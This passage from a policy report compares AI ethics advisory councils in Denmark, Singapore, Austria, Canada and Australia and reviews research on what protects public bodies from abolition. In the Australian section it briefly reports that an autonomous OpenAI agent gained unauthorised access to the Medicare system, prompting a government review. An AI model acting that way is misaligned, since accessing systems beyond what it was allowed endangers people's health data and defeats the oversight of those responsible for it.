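At first, officials from the justice, finance and business ministries ran the secretariat together. The council's first big move was to the National Centre for Ethics, and the interior and health ministry became its host ministry. Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsberetning 2022* records that the transfer was made by royal resolution, which Danish governments use to move tasks between ministries. At the centre, the council shares a secretariat with the Danish Council on Ethics, founded in 1987, and the committees that approve medical research.

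On 1 January 2026 the government placed the ethics centre under the Danish Health Authority. The Finance Ministry said in the 2026 budget that this would allow savings in administrative support, and described the centre as still independent. The centre itself called the change a merger. In a government reorganisation that June, the ministry responsible for the Data Ethics Council lost interior affairs, gained church affairs and became the Ministry of Health and Church.

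The council kept its chair and remit through these changes, so it has changed institutional home without being absorbed. It has also grown to 16 members, according to Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2025*, which the centre's director signed in March 2026. This annual report is much better evidence that the council is still operating than its entry in an OECD database, *Danish Data Ethics Council* (2025), which lists it as active but still gives its plans for 2020.

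The centre's annual accounts give no separate figure for the council. The whole centre had the equivalent of 51 full-time staff in 2025 and spent about 51 million kroner (nearly €7 million), but most of its work concerned medical research. The 2027 budget bill has a single line for the centre excluding the research committees. The finance ministry expects spending under that line to be 12.1 million kroner in 2027, 11.9 million in each of the next two years and 5.5 million in 2030. A drop like that usually means that a temporary grant is ending. Danish governments often renew such grants, but the councils may have to argue for their money in 2029.

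The council's leadership could change even sooner. Busse has been chair since it began, and he will have to leave in 2027 if the original limit of two terms still applies.

### Singapore: a council beside a regulator

Singapore's government announced its Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in June 2018. The council's job was to advise the government on the ethics of commercial AI and help it write voluntary codes for companies. The government attached the council to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, promotes the digital industry, and contains the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission. V. K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, chaired the council, which started with eleven members, including executives from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba.

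The privacy regulator had already started on such a code. On the day the government announced the council, the regulator published a discussion paper proposing a framework for companies that use AI. It released the first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, about five months after the government named the council's members. A second edition followed a year later.

Singapore's framework covers a company's internal responsibilities, its management of data and models, its communication with customers, and how far people should be involved in a decision. The company decides how much human involvement is needed by considering the likelihood and severity of harm. An online shop can let software recommend products without anyone checking, because a bad recommendation does little damage, but software that helps to diagnose an illness should leave the final decision to a doctor.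 Germany's Data Ethics Commission used the same two factors to set its five levels of regulation, whereas Singapore leaves the judgement to the company, with no penalty for getting it wrong.

AI Verify, which IMDA released as a pilot in May 2022, gave companies a way to check some of this. A bank can run test data through its lending software and measure, for example, whether it wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one group more often than from another. The toolkit also tests how robust a system is and how well its output can be explained. For principles that software cannot measure, such as human oversight, the bank answers questions and provides documents as evidence. It then receives a report, but AI Verify sets no pass mark, so the bank or its customers have to decide whether the results are good enough.

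In June 2023 IMDA made the toolkit's code public and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further. The foundation's leading members include Google, IBM and Microsoft. IMDA and the foundation published a framework for generative AI in 2024, and IMDA published one for AI agents in January 2026. Singapore also has an AI safety institute that researches testing methods. This work no longer appears to depend on the advisory council, which may well have lapsed without an announcement. It would take a recent membership list or meeting record to show otherwise.

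The extent of the council's contribution is also uncertain. The early discussion paper suggests that the regulator led and the council commented. Those comments could still have been useful, because a voluntary code works only if companies adopt it, and large companies had people on the council. But IMDA staffed the work, wrote the texts and published them, so it is almost impossible to separate the council's ideas from the regulator's. The case for crediting the council with AI Verify, which came four years after the council was created, is weaker still.

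### What the hosts provided

| | France | Denmark | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Prime minister's decree | Government mandate | Government decision |
| Who appoints members | The prime minister, on ministers' proposals | Ministers; a parliamentary committee nominated two of the original twelve | The government |
| Size | 20 members and a chair | 16, including the chair | 11 at the start |
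| Secretariat | Support from the bioethics committee | National Centre for Ethics | IMDA |
| Budget | No running costs recorded up to 2024 | Part of the centre's budget | No known budget of its own |
| Who may ask for advice | Ministers asked the pilot; the new committee also aims to respond to public concerns | The government; the council can also choose subjects | The government and IMDA |
| Must anyone answer? | No; opinions are consultative | No | No |

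In both France and Denmark, an older ethics committee gave the advisory body an existing secretariat and some protection when ministers changed. The protection is stronger in Denmark, where drug companies and researchers need the ethics centre's committees to approve their trials. No government can therefore simply close the centre, and closing one small council inside it would save little money. The CDEI was not attached to an older committee, and its successor's staff were easy to divide among other teams.

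The Danish arrangement has a drawback, though. The council started out with officials from the ministries responsible for justice, business and digital government, the ones most likely to make decisions about data, but its staff now work under a health authority. Health has become a large part of its programme, with a 2025 report on AI in health and welfare and an online tool for care workers in June 2026. But in 2025 it also reported on generative AI in public administration, online age checks and facial recognition by the police.

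Singapore's council worked through a regulator, IMDA, which could turn its advice into a published framework and then into software, so the council did not have to wait for a minister's reply. The French and Danish councils had no such organisation. But a council that works through a regulator is badly placed to criticise it, and IMDA could do without the council once it had its own experts and a foundation with many member companies.

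### Does anyone listen to the Danish council?

The Danish council is the best test of whether a lasting council changes anything, since it has had seven years to do so. Some of the evidence suggests ministries barely notice it.

In 2023 the climate and energy ministry introduced a bill prepared by its agency for data supply and infrastructure. The agency had not sent the draft to the Data Ethics Council, which had been created four years earlier. Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, an opposition MP, asked the minister to confirm this and to request the council's views. The minister replied in *L 26* (Aagaard, 2023) that the council had not been on the agency's consultation list. The agency then added the council to the list and contacted it about the bill.

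An MP's question produced this small but traceable change in official practice. The council may have helped indirectly, since its chair had introduced it to the same parliamentary committee eight months earlier in a presentation, *En kort indkøring til Dataetisk Råd* (Busse, 2023). A cross-party agreement has also recommended that authorities involve the council in data ethics questions, but only where they consider it relevant.

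The council was again left off a consultation list in December 2025, when the ministry for the elderly sought views on a bill to let local authorities develop and use AI in elderly care. The council replied anyway. Its response, *Høringssvar til høring over udkast til lov om ændring af ældreloven* (Dataetisk Råd, 2025), supported a clear legal basis for such tools but objected to how much the bill left to the minister. Under the draft, the minister could write rules allowing local authorities to use health records and other confidential information to build AI systems, in effect replacing people's consent. The council wanted parliament to keep some control, for example by requiring the minister to consult three of its committees first. It also wanted local authorities to show that a tool had a real benefit, and it asked for criteria for shutting down projects that did not work.

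The council gave its views on about nine legislative proposals in 2025, on subjects from the security service to mobile phones in schools. Nationalt Center for Etik lists them in its annual report without mentioning any effect. This suggests that the centre saw none, because the same report does mention an effect in another case. A European group of medical research ethics committees, which Denmark co-chairs, coordinated advice on a planned EU law on biotechnology, and the centre writes that some of this advice was included in the final proposal.

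Even so, the council has been willing to oppose ministers. Its detailed objections to the elderly care bill challenged the core of the minister's plan. Its facial recognition report, published the same month, risked displeasing the justice ministry by accepting police use in only four narrow situations and calling for a ban on the most intrusive forms, including live recognition in public places. Ministers can probably tolerate such opinions because the council is inexpensive and they do not have to answer it. If they had to explain in writing why they rejected its advice, the council might have more influence, but they would also have more reason to abolish it.

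The facial recognition report could provide better evidence. The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by the police does not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice policy. If the Danish parliament passed a similar ban, it would be choosing to do what the council had recommended, since EU law would not require it.

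## Advisory councils in Austria, Canada and Australia

Austria's Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence stopped work around 2021, and nobody seems to have announced its end. Canada's advisory council on AI got new members in 2025, but a few months later the government asked a temporary task force for ideas on the next national AI strategy. Australia's government spent fifteen months choosing people for a permanent AI advisory body, then cancelled it before it had met. The Australian body was announced later, in 2024, but it shows most directly how governments moved from councils of outside advisers to safety institutes with their own staff.

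### Austria: no announced end

Austria's transport and innovation ministry (now abbreviated BMIMI) presented the council at a conference in Alpbach in 2017. It introduced the first members in a fact sheet (BMIMI, 2017), and they first met on 24 October. A new government took office less than two months later, so the council worked almost entirely for ministers who had not created it.

By November 2018 the council had nine members: seven academics, the chief technology officer of the automation company KEBA, and a staff member of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. The chair, Sabine Köszegi, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also sat on the EU's expert group. The council's mandate was to give the minister regular recommendations and a strategic framework for the ministry's work on robots and AI.

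In its 2018 white paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten*, the council called for "significant" state investment and a few early applications the government could learn from quickly, with controlled test sites for the riskier ones. It also asked for tools to certify and audit AI, and for citizens to help write a national strategy.

In a paper to the Council of Ministers, the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) named the white paper as one basis of the planned strategy, along with international studies and a European Commission document. This is good evidence that ministers took notice, but the strategy, published in 2021 with 64 measures, was weak. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a report by Austria's court of audit (the Rechnungshof), found that most of the measures were general and abstract, and that the strategy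 had no budget and did not assign responsibility for measures to particular ministries. The council's host ministry gave about €422 million to AI-related research projects between 2021 and 2023, but it is hard to credit the council with any of that money because the strategy contained no spending plan.

The best evidence for when the council ended is *policy advising*, a list of posts on the personal website of one member, Coeckelbergh, which dates his membership from 2017 to 2021. The auditors' list of Austria's main AI bodies, based on their work in spring 2024, does not include the council.

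The council's web pages have lasted longer. The fact sheet and the white paper are both on the ministry's website under its present name, which it took in April 2025. The OECD's page *AI in Austria* lists the council among the country's AI policies and gives no end date.

A council can easily lapse, because keeping it going requires officials to choose members, get their agreement and have a minister sign the appointments. If nobody does this, no minister has to explain why. Austria's council may have lapsed this way, or the ministry may have thanked the members privately because the strategy they had been helping with was finished.

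The government set up an AI Policy Forum at the end of 2021 to follow the strategy's progress, but its members were ministry officials. For about two years, Austria apparently had no standing group of outside experts to advise on AI in general. In that time, EU governments negotiated most of the AI Act, and chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Individual experts could still advise ministers, but only if asked.

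Parliament filled the gap in 2024 by passing a law that created an AI advisory board. The chancellor nominates three of its eleven members and the finance minister eight, for their knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology. The board advises the government and RTR, the company that supports Austria's media and telecoms regulators. It first met in February 2024. Three months later the government moved its digital policy staff from the finance ministry to the Chancellery, the latest of several such moves since 2018. Because the board was established by law, its existence did not depend on either ministry, whereas a council that existed only because one ministry wanted it might not have survived the move.

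Köszegi, who served on the old council, is also a member of the new board, according to the government website Digital Austria. Later in 2024 the board joined FORWIT, the government's advisory council on research and technology, in asking the next government to completely revise the AI strategy that the old council had helped to start.

### Canada: new members, but less to do

Canada's government announced its Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019, two years after its national AI strategy. The innovation ministry hosted the council and sought its advice on economic growth and on keeping AI in line with Canadian values. Members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Foteini Agrafioti, who ran the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research laboratory.

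Two working groups produced most of the council's published work. One reported in 2020 on how Canadian companies could turn more AI research into products. The other surveyed the public, held online workshops and recommended ways to help people understand AI. Neither report has a clear link to a law or an official rule. The best-known Canadian AI rule of the period, which requires federal departments to assess the effects of their automated decision systems, took effect in April 2019, before the council existed.

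Researchers and civil society groups objected that the council drew mainly on companies and AI research institutes, which stood to gain from public support for the industry. Few members represented people whom AI might harm. The council also met in private, which may help executives speak more freely but kept outsiders from knowing what advice ministers had received. This mattered most in June 2022, when the government introduced a bill to regulate AI after very little public consultation. The public could not tell whether council members had warned ministers about the problems that critics later found in the bill. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

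Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024. In March 2025 the government renewed the council's membership and set up a separate advisory group on safe and secure AI, chaired by Bengio. The general council continued, but it now shared AI safety, one of its most important subjects, with two newer bodies.

The larger change came that September, when Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, appointed an AI Strategy Task Force and gave it thirty days to gather ideas for a new national strategy. The standing advisory council, which had newly appointed members, was an obvious choice for this work. But Solomon had taken office after those appointments, and may have wanted his own advisers and a quick result. Civil society groups complained that industry was again too prominent.

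None of these steps abolished the council, and its status in 2026 is unclear. A standing council can ask ministers a year later what became of its advice, but a task force disbands when its work is done, so Canada may be losing that kind of follow-up. The practical loss is probably small, because the council had published little to show that it ever questioned ministers in this way.

### Australia: cancelled before the first meeting

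Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, began with a temporary group of twelve experts. They first met on 2 February 2024 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Their job was to help prepare "mandatory guardrails", binding rules for AI in high-risk settings. FST Media reported that the group would run until 30 June, after which the government would consider something more permanent.

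In its May 2024 budget, the Australian government promised a permanent body to provide independent advice from industry, universities and civil society. The A$21.6 million often reported as the body's cost also covered changes to the National AI Centre, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

The next steps are unusually well documented because the Senate ordered the government to release its papers. Evans (2026) described them for ABC News, the public broadcaster, in *AI Body Scrapped After 15 Months of Preparation and $188K Spent*. Officials had narrowed about 270 applicants to twelve nominees. Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it* gives the exact cost as A$188,337, or nearly A$16,000 for each nominee, none of whom took up a seat. The money paid for advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice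 on whether the process was fair.

Husic wrote to the twelve nominees in February 2025 to ask for the documents needed to appoint them. The government won re-election in May, but Husic lost the ministry to Tim Ayres, and the nominees heard almost nothing for six months. In August the department told them that the body would not go ahead. Ayres's office decided not to inform the more than 260 other applicants. The department confirmed the decision publicly only in December, in written answers to Senate questions. Australia's body ended by a decision, but for four months it would have looked to outsiders much like a council awaiting appointments.

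The minister's office prepared to say, if asked, that the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" had made the government reconsider how it obtained expert advice, and that the government was already hearing from experts through meetings and inquiries on the economy. This explanation is not very convincing, because a government has more reason to keep experts available when a subject changes quickly, and AI was changing just as quickly when Husic announced the body.

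The change in policy explains more. Husic's guardrails would probably have needed new legislation, perhaps a separate AI act. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on the economy, recommended pausing them and estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy. Ayres preferred a lighter approach, and Evans reports that dropping the advisory body was part of that change. Ayres did not want the guardrails, so he had little use for a panel that his predecessor had chosen while preparing them, and its members might well have defended the old policy in public.

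Late in 2025 the government instead announced an AI safety institute inside the same department, at a cost of A$29.9 million. A spokesperson told ABC News that the institute would test and monitor AI and advise on gaps in the law "if and as they emerge", without relying "solely" on outside experts. The government had a better argument for this choice, because twelve part-time advisers could not have tested an AI model themselves and would have had to rely on what companies and officials told them, as New York's task force did.

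But the two bodies had different purposes. Civil servants can find out what a model does, while an outside council can publicly tell a minister that the policy is wrong. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute could "tap into" the knowledge of businesses, unions and foreign counterparts. The British government gave a similar reason for closing the CDEI's board in 2023, and the Australian arrangement has the same weakness. The Australian government also planned a committee to review its own use of AI, whose members would all be public servants, according to iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee*.

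The decision took away a place to argue about AI policy, and people with quite different views disliked it. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who had served in the temporary group, wanted earlier regulation and feared that Australia would miss its chance to prevent harm, as he thought it had with social media. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, wanted more attention to companies and said in *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI* that the body should have connected government with business.

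Within a year the government was moving back towards new rules. In July 2026 it announced an Office of AI to coordinate its response to the technology, as reported in The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026). The prime minister and state premiers discussed new AI laws on 26 August, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). In September ministers ordered an urgent review of AI governance because an autonomous OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) describes the review as a test of whether existing laws can deal with such incidents.

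An advisory council probably would not have stopped the OpenAI agent. It might have kept making the case for binding rules to ministers during the year they put those rules aside, although they could have ignored it. The government has since proposed a safety regulator, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. In 2025 Charlton had argued against "creating a new source of authority" for AI and wanted each existing agency to handle the risks in its own field.

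## What protects a public body from abolition

The Australian government cancelled its advisory body after a change of minister, and the British government broke up the CDEI without an act of Parliament. A dozen AI ethics bodies are too few to show whether a statute would have saved the Australian or British one, but political scientists have traced what happened to many hundreds of other public bodies.

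Research suggests that advisory bodies are the easiest kind to close and that a statutory basis makes a body harder to close, though the best evidence for the effect of statutes is American. A statute mainly protects a body from a minister who wants to end it quietly. It does not guarantee that the body will have money or members, or that anyone will listen to it.

### Two counts of American agencies

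American scholars long believed that government agencies hardly ever disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the agencies inside the main federal departments in 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, only 27 (about 15%) had disappeared by 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached almost the opposite result. Lewis used the federal government's official handbook, which has an appendix of closed agencies, to list 426 agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had closed. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure.

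The two findings differ mainly because the researchers counted different bodies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed at two dates, so he missed the many that opened and closed in between, for example from 1933 to 1943. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 federal bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that just over half lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also looked only inside the main departments, where many agencies carried out long-established state functions that no government was likely to give up.

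The count also depends on how an agency's end is defined. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if most of the staff stayed on, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole to another department. The National Biological Service, for example, ended in 1995, although most of its people and tasks moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis's total would be far lower if it included only agencies whose work stopped, because the federal government rarely gives up a function once it is written into law. A 2018 review, which Libgober (2023) quotes, compares researchers in this field to doctors at an autopsy who disagree about the cause of death, while "a third one claims the patient has not died at all".

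Lewis's rule also dates the CDEI's end to January 2025, and not to its change of name a year earlier.

### The yearly risk of closure

The percentage of bodies that closed is hard to compare between studies, because some bodies had fifty years in which to close and others had five. Researchers therefore prefer a hazard rate, the probability that a body that has survived so far will close in the coming year.

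Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. The bodies existed for a combined 5,713 years in that period, and 420 of them ended, which is about 7 endings per 100 bodies each year. At that rate, a government that started with 100 bodies and created no more would lose seven in the first year, six or seven of the remaining 93 in the second, and so on. The table compares these losses with those of a group that faces half the risk.

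| Years since the start | Bodies left at 7% a year | Bodies left at 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 84 |
| 10 | 48 | 70 |
| 20 | 23 | 49 |

Half the risk makes a modest difference at first, but after twenty years it more than doubles the number of survivors.

The example assumes that the risk stays the same as a body gets older, which is not quite true. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the risk for US agencies peaks about five years after their creation. They argue that closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough of its work to judge it. The CDEI roughly fits this pattern. Ministers dropped its planned statute in its third year, closed its board in its fifth and divided its staff in its seventh.

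### Statutes, parties and new ministers

In Lewis's data, agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end in any given year as those that a president or department set up by order. One reason is that closing them takes a new law. Another is that the members of Congress who wrote the original law or vote on the agency's funding may defend the agency. Some of the protection may come from political support and not from the statute, because Congress is more likely to legislate for an agency that already has many supporters there. Lewis also left advisory bodies out of the data, so the result may not apply to an ethics council.

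An agency's yearly risk of abolition also rose by about two-thirds when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both.

Boin and colleagues give only weak support to the idea that statutes protect agencies. Of the 63 bodies they studied, 16 still existed in 2007. The bodies Congress created by statute lasted 36.9 years on average, and the others 22.8 years. After accounting for other differences, such as the kind of work each body did, the researchers found no reliable effect. But with only 63 bodies, the margin of error is so wide that their estimates are compatible with a statute halving the risk of abolition, as Lewis found, or doubling it.

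Boin and colleagues also found that Democrats, the party that had created all of these bodies, ended 83% of those that closed. Several had been set up to relieve the poverty and unemployment of the 1930s, and lost their purpose when the economy recovered. An end date in a body's founding rules made no clear difference to how long it lasted. Some bodies evidently persuaded politicians to keep them open past that date. The researchers concluded that no combination of design features guarantees survival, and that the ability to adapt may matter more.

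Greasley and Hanretty found that a change in the British government's political position made almost no difference to a public body's risk of abolition. In theory, public bodies are less able to protect themselves in Britain, because one party usually controls both the government and the House of Commons, so a new government could easily close everything its rivals had set up. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that bodies may adjust to what new ministers want, or that parties hold back because their rivals could do the same to them later.

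*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) examines British executive agencies, which run services on behalf of ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly when an agency got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

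The two British results are compatible, partly because the studies covered different kinds of bodies and partly because a new minister often belongs to the same party as the old one. All seven secretaries of state responsible for the CDEI up to September 2023 were Conservatives. In Australia, the minister who planned the advisory body and the one who cancelled it were both from the Labor Party.

### Why advisory bodies are easy to close

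Nearly half of the observations in Greasley and Hanretty's data are of advisory bodies, so their study is more relevant to councils like the CDEI's board than the American research is. British bodies that had tasks of their own, such as regulating an industry or awarding grants, faced about half the yearly risk of abolition that advisory bodies did.

O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, found that advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely than other public bodies to survive a British government review. The review covered 901 bodies, and a new government announced its results in October 2010. Ministers said that a body could survive if it did precise technical work, if its decisions about public money had to be impartial, or if it had to establish facts without political interference. A parliamentary committee found that ministers had applied these tests inconsistently,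 so O'Leary looked for other features that predicted which bodies the government proposed to keep. The party that had created a body made no significant difference.

O'Leary counted most mergers as survival. Greasley and Hanretty counted a body as ended if another body absorbed it, as when a horticulture council took over the work of the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003. Advisory bodies did badly under both definitions, so this finding probably doesn't depend on which one is used.

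Advisory bodies are probably vulnerable to abolition because closing one causes little disruption and lets ministers announce that they have cut the number of public bodies. An advisory body seldom has its own budget, and its few staff usually work for the ministry. According to Institute for Government figures in Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 by 2022.

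The 2010 review also shows that a statute can slow a body's abolition. Many of the bodies that ministers wanted to close or change were statutory, so the government had to put a bill through Parliament. O'Leary notes that the bill had a difficult passage, with many amendments and long delays. Ministers could close non-statutory bodies while Parliament was still debating the bill.

Public demand can protect a body too. Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after a decade of food scares had damaged trust in the ministers responsible for both farming and food safety. Greasley and Hanretty cite press reports that the government considered abolishing it in 2010. Ministers kept the agency but took away some of its duties. When companies later sold horse meat as beef, auditors and MPs linked the scandal to those changes. A government that closes a trusted regulator risks being blamed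 for the next disaster, but it risks much less by closing a committee that most people have never heard of.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment had a stronger position than any of the AI ethics councils. The United States Congress created it by statute in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of senators and representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. It had expert staff and a budget of more than $20 million a year, and congressional committees requested its studies. In 23 years it published about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

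Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and their leaders wanted Congress to cut its own budget first. Some of them also thought the office was too slow, or biased towards the Democrats. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save it, but in 1995 Congress left the office out of its spending plans for the following year, and it closed that September. Congress did not repeal the 1972 act, but Lewis reasonably counts the office as ended in 1995.

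Repealing an act and refusing to fund it differ in what happens if legislators do nothing. An act stays in force until a majority changes it, but an agency's money normally runs out at the end of the year, so its supporters have to find a new majority every time. Congress also refused money that year to the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century. Boin and colleagues report that Congress dismantled the bureau within three months, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs.

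Because the act survived, people who wanted to reopen the office needed only money, not a new law. In 2019 a committee of the House of Representatives approved $6 million for this purpose, but the final budget left it out. By then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, was producing technology assessments of its own.

A small British body is even easier to close this way. Parliament votes money to whole departments, and the minister normally decides how much a small office gets. The minister can therefore cut the office's budget without a separate vote.

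### The National Data Guardian

The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' confidential information in health and social care in England, is a closer comparison with the CDEI. Ministers created the post in 2014 without a statute and gave it to Fiona Caldicott, a psychiatrist who had led two reviews of how the health service handled such information. The 2017 Conservative manifesto promised to put the Guardian on a statutory footing and to create a commission on data ethics, an early version of the CDEI.

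The Guardian got its statute in December 2018, a month after ministers had postponed the CDEI's. The post had existed for four years by then, so MPs knew what they were writing into law. It also helped that Peter Bone, a Conservative backbencher, introduced the bill, because the government could support it without finding time for it among its own bills. This avoided the shortage of legislative time that Roger Taylor blamed for the delay to the CDEI's statute.

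Nobody had a legal duty to read the CDEI's advice, whereas under the act health and care organisations must "have regard to" the Guardian's guidance. They may depart from it only after considering it, and they should be able to give a reason.

Caldicott died in February 2021, and Nicola Byrne took over within about two months. Byrne was still in the post in 2025, the year DSIT divided up the CDEI's staff. Under the statute, no minister could have ended the Guardian's office in the same way.

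The statute alone does not explain why the Guardian has lasted. In 2016 the government abandoned care.data, a plan to collect family doctors' records in a central database, after patients and doctors objected. Ministers need patients' trust if they want to use health records, and an independent Guardian helps them earn it. The post might well have lasted without a statute, for much the same reason that the Food Standards Agency survived in 2010.

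### The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner

The UK government tried to abolish the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a statutory office. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 created two separate posts, and one person has held both since 2021. The biometrics commissioner reviews how the police keep and use DNA profiles and fingerprints. The surveillance camera commissioner encourages public authorities to follow a code of practice on cameras in public places. The office has a stronger role than an advisory council because the police need the biometrics commissioner's consent to keep the DNA of some people who were arrested but never convicted.

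In 2023 ministers introduced a data protection bill that would have abolished both posts and moved some of the work to the judge who oversees phone tapping and other secret surveillance. Fraser Sampson, the commissioner at the time, left at the end of October. Ministers appointed Tony Eastaugh to replace him that December, while the bill was still before Parliament. The prime minister called an election for July 2024, and the bill fell because Parliament had not passed it. The next government left the abolition out of its own data law.

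Luck played a part in this, because the bill would probably have passed if the election had come a few months later. But the government needed a bill because the office was protected by statute, and the election came before the bill could pass. If the commissioner had served only at a minister's discretion, the government could have closed the office by announcement in 2023.

But the statute did not keep the office running normally. Eastaugh left in August 2024, and for months nobody held either post. The 2012 act requires the Home Secretary to appoint commissioners, but it sets no deadline and no penalty for delay. The abolition plan probably also made recruitment harder, because few good candidates want a job that may soon disappear.

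By November 2026 the office was active again under William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling. That month, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported his warning about the police there. A week later, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026) gave his response to the British government's plans for the technology. The government intends to set rules for police use in England and Wales through a Police Reform Bill. Webster supported the idea but wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (EconoTimes, 2026). If ministers replace the commissioner as part of these changes, they will again need a bill that MPs can debate and amend.

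### What an act leaves undecided

A post or body created by statute remains in law until a government persuades the legislature to remove it, which gives opponents of closure a bill and a scheduled vote to campaign against. An ordinary advisory council can lapse if politicians do nothing, as Austria's apparently did.

That protection covers only what the act settles. Neither the 1972 act nor the 2012 act could prevent an office from running out of money or going without a commissioner, because both problems arose through inaction. Congress's National AI Advisory Committee has the same weakness. Legislators could set a deadline for appointments in the act, or let a deputy take over during a vacancy. Funding is harder to secure, because a later legislature can always change the budget.

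Neglect is the hardest problem to solve by law. Parliament could have made it a legal duty for the British government to answer the CDEI within six months, as it had promised to do, but a minister can meet such a duty by sending a letter and then take no action.

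## Which design features went with survival and which with influence

The features that went with survival were mostly different from those that went with influence. Of the twelve bodies compared here, only the French and Danish councils have dated activity in 2026, and both rely on the staff of an older ethics institution. The three that most clearly changed a law or an official rule were the EU's expert group, the NSCAI and the CDEI, none of which still exists. Full-time officials did much of the drafting for these three, and someone in government could use what they produced.

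### Twelve bodies and a comparison

The table includes Australia's cancelled body, although it came later than the others, and adds the National Data Guardian for comparison. A "waiting user" is an official, regulator or committee that was already preparing a law, code or strategy and needed advice for it.

| Body | Start | Legal basis | Fixed term | Own staff and budget | Reports to a legislature | Duty on government to reply | Information power | Waiting user | Fate | Strongest traceable effect |
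|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEI (UK) | 2018 | Ministers' decision | No | Yes, from its ministry | Through the minister, until 2021 | Promised, not in law | No | Partly | Absorbed, 2025 | Register of public bodies' algorithms |
| EU expert group | 2018 | Commission decision | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Expired, 2020 | Requirements in the AI Act |
| German commission | 2018 | Government decision | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Expired, 2019 | Possibly the EU's risk levels |
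| New York task force | 2018 | Statute | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Expired after its report | A city post, since abolished |
| NSCAI (US) | 2018 | Statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None known | Yes | Expired, 2021 | Parts of a defence act |
| National AI Advisory Committee (US) | 2022 | Statute | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear since 2025 | None clear |
| French committee | 2019 | Decree, since 2024 | No, after a pilot | Shared | No | No | No | No | Active in 2026 | None clear |
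| Danish council | 2019 | Government mandate | No | Shared | Advises parliament | No | No | No | Active in 2026 | A place on one agency's consultation list |
| Singaporean council | 2018 | Government decision | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Comments on a voluntary code |
| Austrian council | 2017 | Ministry decision | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Lapsed, about 2021 | Credit in plans for a national strategy |
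| Canadian council | 2019 | Ministry decision | No | No | No | No | No | No | New members in 2025, then unclear | None clear |
| Australian body | Announced 2024 | Government decision | No | Planned | No | No | No | Until the minister changed | Cancelled, 2025 | None |
| *National Data Guardian (England)* | 2014 | Statute, since 2018 | No | Office hosted by NHS England | Yes | No, but care bodies must consider guidance | No | Yes | Active in 2026 | Part of the NHS data security test |

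### Law, end dates and hosts

Three of the twelve bodies, all American, had a statutory basis. Two closed when the law required. The third, the National AI Advisory Committee, still formally exists, but its first members' terms ended in 2025. None of these cases shows a statute protecting a working AI ethics body from a government that wanted to close it, so the best evidence for that protection comes from other kinds of public body.

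Four of the bodies had an end date, and all four lasted until it. The EU group and the NSCAI got extensions and had clear effects on legislation. The German commission may have influenced the EU's risk levels, while New York's task force mainly produced a city government post that a new mayor abolished.

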